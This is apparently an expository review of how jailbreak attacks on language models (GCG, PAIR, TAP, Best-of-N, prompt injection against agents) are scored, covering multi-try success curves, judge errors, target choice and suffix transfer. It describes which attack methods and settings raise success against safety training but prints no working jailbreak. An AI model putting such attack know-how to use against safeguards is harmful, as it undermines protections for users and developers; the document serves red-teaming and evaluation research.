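If two attacks each succeed on 60% of requests after 100 tries, but $\alpha$ is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts success rates of 84% and 68% after 1,000 tries. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) An experimenter can therefore estimate much of a success curve without running every attempt.

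The curves of different attacks can cross, as TAP's and Best-of-N's did in He and colleagues' experiment. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N's random alterations succeeded less often than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan asked whether an optimized suffix changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), the share of requests still unbroken after $k$ replies follows

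$$1 - \text{ASR}@k \approx C\,k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

Without a suffix, $\mu$ was about zero, so the unbroken share fell slowly, as a power of $k$. With suffixes from GCG or prompts from AutoDAN, $\mu$ was positive on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, and the share fell exponentially. On a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, the share still fell as a power of $k$ under attack.

The safest requests explain this. If some are almost perfectly safe, they stay unbroken through a very large number of tries and eventually make up most of the unbroken requests. No request can stay unbroken for long if the attack has some minimum chance of breaking even the safest one on each try. For example, if an attack with $\nu = 0.4$ leaves 40% of requests unbroken after 10 replies, about 6% remain unbroken after 1,000 replies when $\mu$ is zero. Practically none do when $\mu$ is 0.01, which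 corresponds to a minimum chance of 1% per reply.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both patterns. It reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the exponential part is consistent with an effect of small datasets. Any finite set of requests has a hardest member, and if that request has some chance of success, the share of requests still unbroken must eventually fall exponentially. A larger set would probably include harder requests and delay the shift to exponential decline. This objection weakens Halder and colleagues' claim about a new law, but not the simpler finding that a suffix can make the hardest requests in a given set easier to break. That finding agrees with the results on the deeply aligned model, where GCG helped most because plain sampling had almost no chance of success.

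### Prompts that have to work more than once

Best-of-many scoring counts prompts that worked by luck as successes. Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that Best-of-N had found 100 times each at temperature 1. On text, they got harmful replies about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% for Gemini Pro to 46% for Claude Sonnet. These prompts had already succeeded once, so the typical Best-of-N prompt must work much less often. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding wording that reliably works.

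Monteuuis and colleagues tried to measure the same weakness by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%, but the abstract reports a largest drop of 30 points.

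However, the drop seems to reflect inconsistency in the judge rather than in the target's replies. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate after ten verdicts was exactly the same as after one, in every configuration. If each verdict had concerned a fresh reply from the target, some prompts should have failed on a later try even with a perfectly consistent judge. The ten verdicts therefore seem to concern the same reply. Hughes and colleagues' 30% is better evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable.

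Both studies leave open how gradient-optimized attacks would compare. Monteuuis and colleagues found that PAIR still ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, under the stricter rule, but they didn't test GCG. Their main text also describes an evaluation set of only ten prompts, so one changed result can move a success rate by ten percentage points. GCG might do well on a test of reliability, since its search raises the probability of a reply that agrees to the request rather than relying on repeated sampling to produce one. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, its finished suffixes succeeded on only about a third of requests when one reply was sampled per request.

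### Which rule fits which attacker

An attacker who wants one harmful answer and can recognize a good one should be scored on the best of many replies. For this attacker, a fair test gives GCG as many scored replies as it gives PAIR. The same rule applies to an attacker on a commercial service, though the provider may allow far fewer than 50 tries.

An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one gains much less from repetition. If 5% of replies contain working instructions, a novice with fifty replies has probably received at least one good answer but doesn't know which it is. For that person, the average success rate of a single reply is a better measure than the chance that at least one reply succeeds. It also fits someone who sells a prompt or builds it into a program that sends it once.

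When a task has several steps that must all work, the relevant figure is the chance that every step succeeds. A prompt that works 90% of the time gets through ten independent steps only about 35% of the time. A developer with millions of users has to worry about even rare replies, because one that appears once in 10,000 tries will still reach some users.

Scoring an attack on one deterministic reply takes little compute and is fairly easy to reproduce, though few real attackers would stop after one. The score can also approximate the average over random replies. Across all of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, deterministic replies succeeded 16.4% of the time and single random replies 14.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But one reply can't be used to estimate the best result from many, since two attacks that score the same on one reply may score very differently after fifty.

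## How the judge changes the ranking

Researchers often use a judge built by someone else to decide which replies are jailbreaks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on a definition from earlier work or on whatever their judge had been built to detect. Changing the judge can therefore change the definition of success as well as the errors made in applying it. A change of judge is probably why PAIR and GCG switched places on Vicuna between the PAIR paper and JailbreakBench.

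### What each kind of judge counts as success

The simplest kind of judge only looks for refusal phrases, so it counts jokes, nonsense and off-topic answers as successful jailbreaks. It also counts harmful answers as failures if they contain a listed phrase, and the list that Wan and colleagues took from the GCG paper includes "never" and "is not".

Reply length also affects this kind of judge, and alone moved success rates by up to 30 points in Mazeika and colleagues' tests. When the target is deterministic, allowing a longer reply only adds text to the end, which can introduce a refusal phrase but can't remove one. Cutting replies short can therefore raise the success rate but can't lower it.

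A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained to label replies. Llama Guard checks whether a text is unsafe according to a list of categories. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the reply does the harmful thing requested. A reply doesn't count if it only discusses the subject or is very short or vague. Replies with warnings or errors in computer code can still count, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the target's safety training separately from its skill.

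When a general language model such as GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B acts as the judge, its written instructions define what counts as success. Wan and colleagues found that these instructions range from a one-line request for a score to a long set of rules.

Some judges grade replies on a scale. The best known is StrongREJECT. The paper that introduced it in 2024 showed that many attacks with high success rates obtain "empty" jailbreaks, replies that don't refuse but contain little of substance, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Turning ratings into a success rate requires a cutoff, and the choice can matter a great deal. Wan and colleagues tested one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5. GCG's success rate was 4.6% when a rating of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. The cutoff barely changed the results from another judge, which used a scale from 0 to 10,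 because nearly all its ratings were at one end or the other.

Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on replies chosen to expose their weaknesses. The table shows how often each judge gave the right verdict.

| Judge | Refuses first, then complies | Harmless text | Harmful, but answers a different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 28% | 35% |
| Llama Guard | 51% | 99% | 73% |
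| GPT-4 with the PAIR paper's instructions | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 96% | 98% | 93% |

The last column matters most for attacker models, which can rewrite a request until it becomes a different one. GPT-4, judging with the PAIR paper's instructions, accepted about a fifth of the harmful replies that answered other requests.

### Two validations with opposite results

Researchers choose a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Chao and colleagues compared judges on 300 replies for JailbreakBench, and Llama-3-70B agreed with people most often. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 replies and found that HarmBench's classifier was the most accurate, while Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions missed 42% of the successful jailbreaks. The table gives the results for the four judges that both studies tested. A false positive is a failed attack that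 the judge counts as successful.

| Judge | Sample | Agreement with people | False positives | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | JailbreakBench | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| | Boreiko and colleagues | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| HarmBench's classifier | JailbreakBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| | Boreiko and colleagues | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 2 | JailbreakBench | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
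| | Boreiko and colleagues | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama Guard | JailbreakBench | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| | Boreiko and colleagues | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The two versions of Llama Guard did about equally well on both samples, so neither sample was harder for all the judges. Each sample contained something that affected one of the other two judges in particular.

Harmless questions probably lowered the HarmBench classifier's agreement with people, which was 78.3% across JailbreakBench's 300 replies. A hundred of those replies answer questions from XSTest, a collection of innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. The classifier looks for replies that do what the request asked, so it can accept a helpful answer about balloons. The published error rates imply that it wrongly accepted 51 replies, and Chao and colleagues report that many of these mistakes were on the XSTest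 questions. If 40 of the 51 were, its agreement with people on the 200 replies to actual attacks would be 87.5%. Comparisons of attacks don't normally include harmless questions, so the 78.3% understates how well the classifier does in them.

By contrast, Boreiko and colleagues' sample suited the classifier because it consisted of replies to the first 50 HarmBench requests, and Mazeika and colleagues had trained the classifier on replies to HarmBench requests.

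For Llama-3-70B, the difference probably comes from the instructions and how well they fit the requests. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often failed to identify which subjects to treat as harmful. When they gave it instructions with a list of categories, it missed only 6% of successes, although its false positives rose from 3% to 10%. The requests in JailbreakBench's sample came from AdvBench and are blunt and repetitive, so the harm may have been obvious without a list. The sample was also narrow because 160 of its 200 attacks had been generated on Vicuna.

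Gao provides a third set of error rates for HarmBench's classifier, based on 596 replies that Mazeika and colleagues had used to validate it. Three people had labeled each reply, and the classifier agreed with the majority 90% of the time, slightly less than the 93% in the HarmBench paper. It missed under 3% of the successes, and its published precision implies a false-positive rate of about 16%. Its false-positive rates on the three samples are thus 4%, 16% and 27%, so a judge's error rate on one set of replies may not carry over to another attack or target.

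### From the true rate to the reported one

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $s$ of requests and the judge sees one reply to each. Let $q$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true successes it accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The reported success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = s\,q + (1-s)\,f.$$

With the error rates from Boreiko and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier would report a true success rate of 50% as

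$$0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 43\%,$$

while Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions would report it as

$$0.5 \times 0.58 + 0.5 \times 0.03 \approx 31\%.$$

With JailbreakBench's error rates, the same two judges would give 57% and 53%. The differences are large, but not large enough to explain on their own why GCG scored 34% on Llama-2 in one benchmark and 3% in another.

False positives matter more when an attack rarely works. If an attack's true success rate were 5%, the rate measured with HarmBench's classifier would be about 8%, and nearly half of the replies counted as successes would be false positives. Boreiko and colleagues reported success rates of 4% or less for PAIR on five of the six Llama models. A false-positive rate of 4% could produce such scores for an attack that never worked, although the false-positive rate is probably lower when most replies are plain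 refusals.

Judges disagreed widely in Gao's experiment. People labelled 45% of the 596 replies harmful. The published precision and recall imply that HarmBench's classifier labelled 53% harmful, and that three small language models, all given the same short instructions, labelled 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. Gao didn't tune those instructions, and none of the three models has more than about 7 billion parameters, so a larger judge with better instructions would probably do better. Gao and others have also found that judges can overlook harmful content when harmless text surrounds it.

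Larger models also disagree as judges. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, compared two candidate judges for multi-turn conversations on the same 190 turns. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the turns as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o applied the label and GPT-5.2 didn't.

None of this changes the order of two attacks if the judge makes the same errors on both. Subtracting the formula for attack B from the formula for attack A gives

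$$\text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_B = (q - f)(s_A - s_B).$$

As long as the judge accepts true successes at a higher rate ($q$) than failures ($f$), the better attack stays ahead, but its measured lead shrinks to $q - f$ times the true lead. Using Boreiko and colleagues' error rates, a true lead of 20 points would appear as 16 points with HarmBench's classifier and 11 with Llama-3-70B.

The judge can change the ranking when its error rates differ between attacks. Suppose that A succeeds on 50% of requests and B on 45%, and that the judge accepts 70% of A's successes, 90% of B's, and 5% of each attack's failures. The reported rates are then about 38% for A and 43% for B, so B ranks above A even though it succeeds less often.

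Wan and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge changes the ranking in practice by giving the same 2,080 replies to eight judges. Half the replies came from a short run of GCG, and half from an attack that edits the target's internal processing to stop it from refusing. All eight ranked the second attack ahead, by 58 to 91 points. A gap that wide is almost impossible for a judge to reverse, so the result is only weak evidence that judges would agree on closer comparisons, such as GCG against PAIR.

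In the GCG half, however, the judges ranked the two target models differently. HarmBench's classifier put GCG's success rate at 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The moderation tool evaluates only the reply, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. One of the researchers labeled all 1,040 GCG replies by hand and found that the success rates were nearly the same, at 4.2% on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3.

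All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failures. But they split on 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labeled as successes. High overall agreement between judges may therefore mean only that they all recognize a refusal.

### Errors that favor one attack

A judge's errors probably differ between attacks, because the attacks fail in different ways. Some of GCG's failures will be replies that agree, restate the request and then provide nothing. A search for refusal phrases would count such a reply as a successful jailbreak, but it counts as safe under the instructions that Chao and colleagues gave Llama Guard for JailbreakBench. An attacker model is more likely to fail by drifting away from the original request. Templates that use ciphers may get replies that a judge can't decode. HarmBench's criteria accept only replies that are in English or that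 an English speaker could easily recognize as harmful.

The Vicuna results suggest that these differences are real. Llama Guard accepted only 39% of the true successes in JailbreakBench's sample. At that rate, GCG could have scored at most 39% in the PAIR paper, even if all its replies had been harmful, but it scored 56%. Llama Guard must have recognized a much larger share of GCG's successes in that experiment than of the successes in JailbreakBench's sample, where half the attacks came from PAIR.

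*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive rescoring of the same replies, using both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT to score 5.27 million of them. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Developers had derived four of the models from the same Mistral model, so even closely related targets can produce replies that affect the judges differently.

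An error of this kind is more likely to overturn a small lead than a large one. On the 19 open models in HarmBench, GCG averaged 69.1% attack success and TAP 64.4%. If the classifier accepted 90% of GCG's successes and 84% of TAP's, with no false positives, both attacks would have a true success rate of about 77%, and the six-point difference in sensitivity would explain the whole lead. On Llama-2-7B, GCG led PAIR by 34.5% to 7.5%. For missed successes alone to explain that lead, the classifier would have had to miss at least 78% of PAIR's successes, even if it caught all of GCG's, which is hard to believe.

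Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with human raters on replies to GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, plain requests and a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. The replies came from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, tested on 100 HarmBench requests. The researchers and hired labelers rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and counted a reply as harmful if it was rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher.

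On a sample of half harmful and half harmless replies, the four judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on replies to plain requests from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. JailJudge's performance varied by attack. It scored a random harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a random harmless one 64% of the time for ordinary GCG and 48% of the time for the judge-guided version. Each figure may rest on only a hundred or so replies, so part of that gap could be chance.

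The near-chance results show that other judges mostly can't catch StrongREJECT's mistakes, not that they are usually no better than a coin flip. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that StrongREJECT had already accepted, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. On a balanced sample of these replies, a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would be right exactly 50% of the time. Missing these mistakes is still a serious problem for comparing attacks, because a success rate counts the accepted replies. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies they labeled, or 22%, as harmful.

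A majority vote can't be relied on to correct the judges' errors, because the judges evidently share many of the same weaknesses. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. In another test, Schwinn and colleagues selected the replies on which three of the judges were wrong and checked the fourth. For most of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

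### False positives over many tries

So far the judge has seen one reply per request. When an attack counts as successful if any of its replies passes, each failed try is another chance for a false positive. Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks with many tries are more likely to overstate their performance for this reason. With a false-positive rate of 4% and 34 tries, the average number of queries PAIR made on Vicuna in JailbreakBench, an attack that never truly worked could still appear to succeed on

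$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{34} \approx 75\%$$

of requests. An attack that submits one reply per request, as GCG usually does, would appear to succeed on 4%.

The 75% is an upper limit because it assumes that the judge's errors on different tries are independent. Replies to the same request are often similar, so a judge that correctly rejects the first will often reject the rest. The errors were far from independent in the PAIR paper's results on Llama-2, where Llama Guard rejected all 8,640 replies from PAIR's failed runs. At the 9% false-positive rate from JailbreakBench's validation, it would have accepted hundreds. Most of Llama-2's replies were probably plain refusals, which classifiers almost never mistake for successful jailbreaks. False positives are more likely on a target such as Vicuna, which often engages with the subject without giving what the request asked for.

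Best-of-N is the attack most exposed to judge errors because it can make up to 10,000 attempts. Even if the judge wrongly accepted only one failed reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, a full run of failed replies would have a 63% chance of being counted as a success. Hughes and colleagues added human checks to their evaluation of Best-of-N.

### A judge inside the attack

PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N stop when their own judge accepts a reply, so the reply sent for final scoring is the first one that judge accepted, either because it was harmful or because the judge made a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the original PAIR and TAP papers used the same judge for the final scoring, and they supply a separate classifier for use during attacks.

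Scoring replies with a separate judge from the one used during the attack helps less than one might expect, because the two can make the same errors. On about 600 labeled replies, HarmBench's classifier for use during attacks made 51 errors and its final classifier made 41. They shared 26 of these errors, compared with the three or four expected if the errors were unrelated. A reply that the first classifier mislabels would thus have roughly an even chance of being mislabeled by the second. Mazeika and colleagues trained the two classifiers from different base models but on overlapping data, so judges from different developers may share fewer errors.

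GCG can't select for a judge's mistakes in this way unless the experimenter samples many replies to its suffix and counts only the best one. Schwinn and colleagues group PAIR with GCG as attacks that don't use a judge's feedback, although they describe PAIR as using it. Their grouping therefore doesn't show how much PAIR gains from its judge.

Their results for Best-of-N are clearer. They estimated each attack's true success rate by multiplying its measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also rated as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. A similar correction could change the comparisons in which Best-of-N beat TAP at large budgets, since an automated judge also scored those.

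The correction is rough because it treats each successful request as if only one reply had passed the judge. If 22% of accepted replies are truly harmful, a request with one accepted reply has a 22% chance of being a real jailbreak, but a request with ten has a 92% chance if the replies are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

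Multiplying by precision also ignores the successes that the judge missed. In Gao's experiment, it brings the 53% from HarmBench's classifier down to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. For the language model that accepted only 3% of the replies, it makes the estimate slightly worse. Solving the earlier formula for $s$ corrects both kinds of error:

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} - f}{q - f}.$$

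However, researchers have to measure $q$ and $f$ separately for each attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack should check about 100 examples by hand. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to correct a success rate that depends on many tries. If a judge wrongly accepts four of 100 failed replies, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 10%. Over 34 independent tries, false-positive rates of 1% and 10% would produce false successes on 29% and 97% of requests, respectively.

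Having people check the successes directly takes less work. An attack that stops at the first reply the judge accepts produces at most one such reply per request, so a comparison on JailbreakBench's 100 requests would need at most 100 human verdicts for each attack on each target. This would remove the false positives from PAIR's and GCG's scores, but it wouldn't recover successes the judge missed.

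## How the choice of targets and requests changes the ranking

Removing a few target models changes HarmBench's averages considerably. On the 19 open models that GCG attacked directly, it beat TAP by 5 points on standard requests. Excluding the three Llama-2 models would cut that lead to 1 point, while excluding only R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG, would raise it to 9. All three averages use the same attacks, budgets and judge, so whether GCG looks clearly better than TAP or about equal to it depends only on the choice of targets.

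### Two models with opposite safety training

Mazeika and colleagues made R2D2 by training the base version of Mistral-7B on attacks that kept adapting to it. They maintained a pool of 180 GCG prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool and ran five GCG steps on each against the current model. They then adjusted the model to make the opening that GCG was optimizing for less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The closest comparison is Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model but has almost no safety training. The table gives success rates on all 400 text requests, in percent.

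| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 69.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

GCG's success rate was 64 points lower on R2D2 than on Zephyr, while PAIR's was 11 points lower and TAP's was 6 points lower. TAP succeeded 11 times as often as GCG on R2D2, but GCG succeeded more than three times as often as TAP on Llama-2-7B. An experimenter who used only R2D2 as the hard target would therefore rank TAP above GCG, the reverse of the ranking on Llama-2-7B. The paper's text gives GCG's success rate as 5.9% on R2D2 and 31.8% on Llama-2-7B, which differs slightly from its full results.

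R2D2's training did more than teach it to recognize odd suffixes. On the standard set, asking directly succeeded 83% of the time with Zephyr and 1% with R2D2, and human-written templates fell from 83% to 5%. Only attacks that reword the request still worked well. GCG also had a problem of its own, because the training raised exactly the loss that GCG tries to lower, and GCG could no longer bring it down. The PAIR and TAP results suggest that R2D2 may still comply without opening its reply in the way GCG targets. GCG's failure is therefore evidence against its choice of loss on this model, but not against gradients in general.

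Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is the reverse case. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B further, using reinforcement learning on harmful prompts in ordinary language. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both versions in their ten-step experiment. The table gives the TFLOPs each attack needed to reach 50% on HarmBench, with its final success rate in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
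| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

PAIR's lead over GCG shrank from 62 points to 8, and the templates overtook PAIR. Switching to this model didn't reverse the order of GCG and PAIR, as switching to R2D2 had. PAIR still needed less than a quarter of GCG's compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the result to SafeRL being trained on natural language, since GCG's token sequences are often unlike anything in that training. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled. The PAIR results suggest that SafeRL may be more likely than the original model to comply with plain requests. PAIR's first prompt is the plain request, and at the smallest budgets PAIR did better against SafeRL than against the original model. GCG also starts close to the plain request, and 189 TFLOPs allows only about two or three steps per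 request, enough to change a couple of tokens.

Both results would follow if the judge labeled more of SafeRL's replies to plain requests unsafe than the original model's. SafeRL may discuss a subject cautiously where the original model refuses outright, and the judge's instructions make it hard for such replies to count as safe. If so, GCG's gain has little to do with gradients. Comparing the two models' replies at the first step would show whether this is the case.

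### Training stages

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu3-8B after each stage of its training. The first stage after the base model teaches it to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third rewards answers that a program can check. The figures mean the same as in the last table.

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
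|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Example answers | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Checkable answers | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model resisted all three attacks best after the first of these stages, and later training undid part of the protection. Across the stages, the templates first lead PAIR by 8 points, then trail it by 8, then lead by 11. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that rewards for checkable answers displaced careful refusals.

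A study of 13 open models, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), seems to contradict them. It found that models whose developers had used preference training for safety, such as Llama-2 and Gemma, were extremely hard to break with GCG. GCG broke models trained only to imitate safe answers faster and more often. One of these, which Meade and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, compared with none for Llama-2 itself. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests therefore poorly predicts how well a model will resist an optimized suffix.

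The two studies are compatible if the content of the preferences matters more than the training method. Preference training that rewards refusing harmful requests can make a model harder to jailbreak, while training aimed mostly at other qualities can make it easier.

### Model size

GCG needed 20 TFLOPs to reach 50% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 400 on the 7-billion-parameter one, a 20-fold rise. The compute needed rose only 2.8-fold for the templates, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, and 2.5-fold for PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater model size protects strongly against GCG but little against templates.

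Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. GCG runs the target many times per step, while most of a template step's compute goes to the judge, whose size stays the same. With the shorter text lengths estimated earlier, a GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 110 on the largest. The number of steps GCG needed therefore rose about fourfold, compared with a little more than twofold for the templates. Larger models did resist GCG more than they resisted the templates, relative to the smallest model. GCG's ten-step success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' fell from 99% to 94%. But this gap is much smaller than the compute figures suggest.

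Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Against the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 34.5%, 28% and 36% of standard requests, and PAIR succeeded on 7.5%, 15% and 7.5%. Success rates differed far more between families than between sizes within a family.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The largest Qwen2.5 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested is only as big as HarmBench's smallest model, so the two size ranges barely overlap. HarmBench also gave GCG a full-length search, so a model that took longer to break would still count as broken. Unlike HarmBench, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success falls as models grow, and suggests that the loss guiding the search is more irregular in larger models.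 *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* offers preliminary evidence of the same trend, but again within Qwen2.5, so it adds little about other model families.

### What transferred suffixes measure

Results on closed models can't show whether gradients help, because outsiders can use GCG on them only by transfer. GCG's success rates in JailbreakBench, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, measure how well suffixes optimized on Vicuna transfer. PAIR uses more information about the target in that comparison, because it revises its prompts based on the target's replies, while an attacker who transfers a finished suffix learns nothing from them.

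HarmBench shows roughly how much GCG loses when its suffixes are transferred, because Mazeika and colleagues tested both direct and transferred suffixes on the same open models. Averaged over the 19 models, direct GCG succeeded on 69.1% of standard requests and transferred suffixes on 58.5%. TAP succeeded on 64.4%, so GCG would have ranked below it with transferred suffixes alone. The true loss is probably larger, since the researchers had likely optimized the transferred suffixes on some of the 19 models. On Qwen-14B, the rate fell from 83.5% with direct suffixes to 46% with transferred ones.

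On Orca-2-7B, by contrast, borrowed suffixes succeeded on 82.4% of requests, compared with 56% for suffixes found using Orca's own gradients. A single GCG run can evidently miss more effective suffixes, even when the attacker has the model's weights.

GCG suffixes transfer to other models less reliably than early results suggested. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Meade and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same groups of source models and measured how much a suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. Two of three suffixes optimized on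 both Llama-2 models failed on those same models, so variation between GCG runs explains part of the problem.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this variation on a larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, then tried each of the 10,000 resulting suffixes on the other 99 requests. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was optimized for but work on others. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in transfer.

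A "refusal direction" inside the model, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts, mattered more. Requests that produced less activity along this direction were easier to break, and suffixes that shifted activity further away from it transferred better. Transfer scores also depend on which source model the experimenter picked, since suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama.

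More recently, Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes to Qwen3-8B, as a stand-in for a closed model, and succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests. It is unclear which source model they used, because they name the preference-trained Tulu3-8B when describing the setup but Qwen2.5-0.5B when reporting the results. The reported efficiency of 0.0049 per TFLOP suggests the smaller model. If efficiency is average success divided by compute, a success rate of at most 15% implies at most 31 TFLOPs per request. GCG reached 50% success with 20 TFLOPs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but needed 521 on the preference-trained Tulu3-8B.

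If the small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was the source, most of these suffixes were barely optimized, because GCG stopped once a suffix worked on the source, and that usually took only a step or two. Ehghaghi and colleagues infer that more compute wouldn't raise success on Qwen3-8B because the curve levels off, but it may level off only because the searches had ended. They also give no success rate for Qwen3-8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may be requests it would have answered anyway.

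Transfer to stronger models looks even worse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG and TAP on prompt injection against AI agents. Injections optimized on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time.

### Old attacker models and new targets

How well PAIR and TAP work depends on the model that writes their prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and two similar attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned the open attacker models not to refuse. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and it succeeded on a request if HarmBench's judge classified any reply as a successful jailbreak.

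To measure capability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. Success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Write $a$ and $t$ for the two scores as fractions, and $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The fitted curve is

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\left[\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)\right] + b,$$

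with median values of $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$ across targets. The ASR here is that of the best of the four attacks. The next table works out what the formula predicts for some round scores.

| Attacker's score | Target scores 62% | Target scores 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 62% | 31% | 5% |
| 85% | 80% | 31% |

Changing only the attacker model can raise the success rate against the same target from 4% to 80%. Few of the gaps between GCG and PAIR in earlier experiments are that large. The formula describes typical models, so individual ones may differ, but it implies that a PAIR score is hard to interpret unless the attacker model is roughly as capable as the target.

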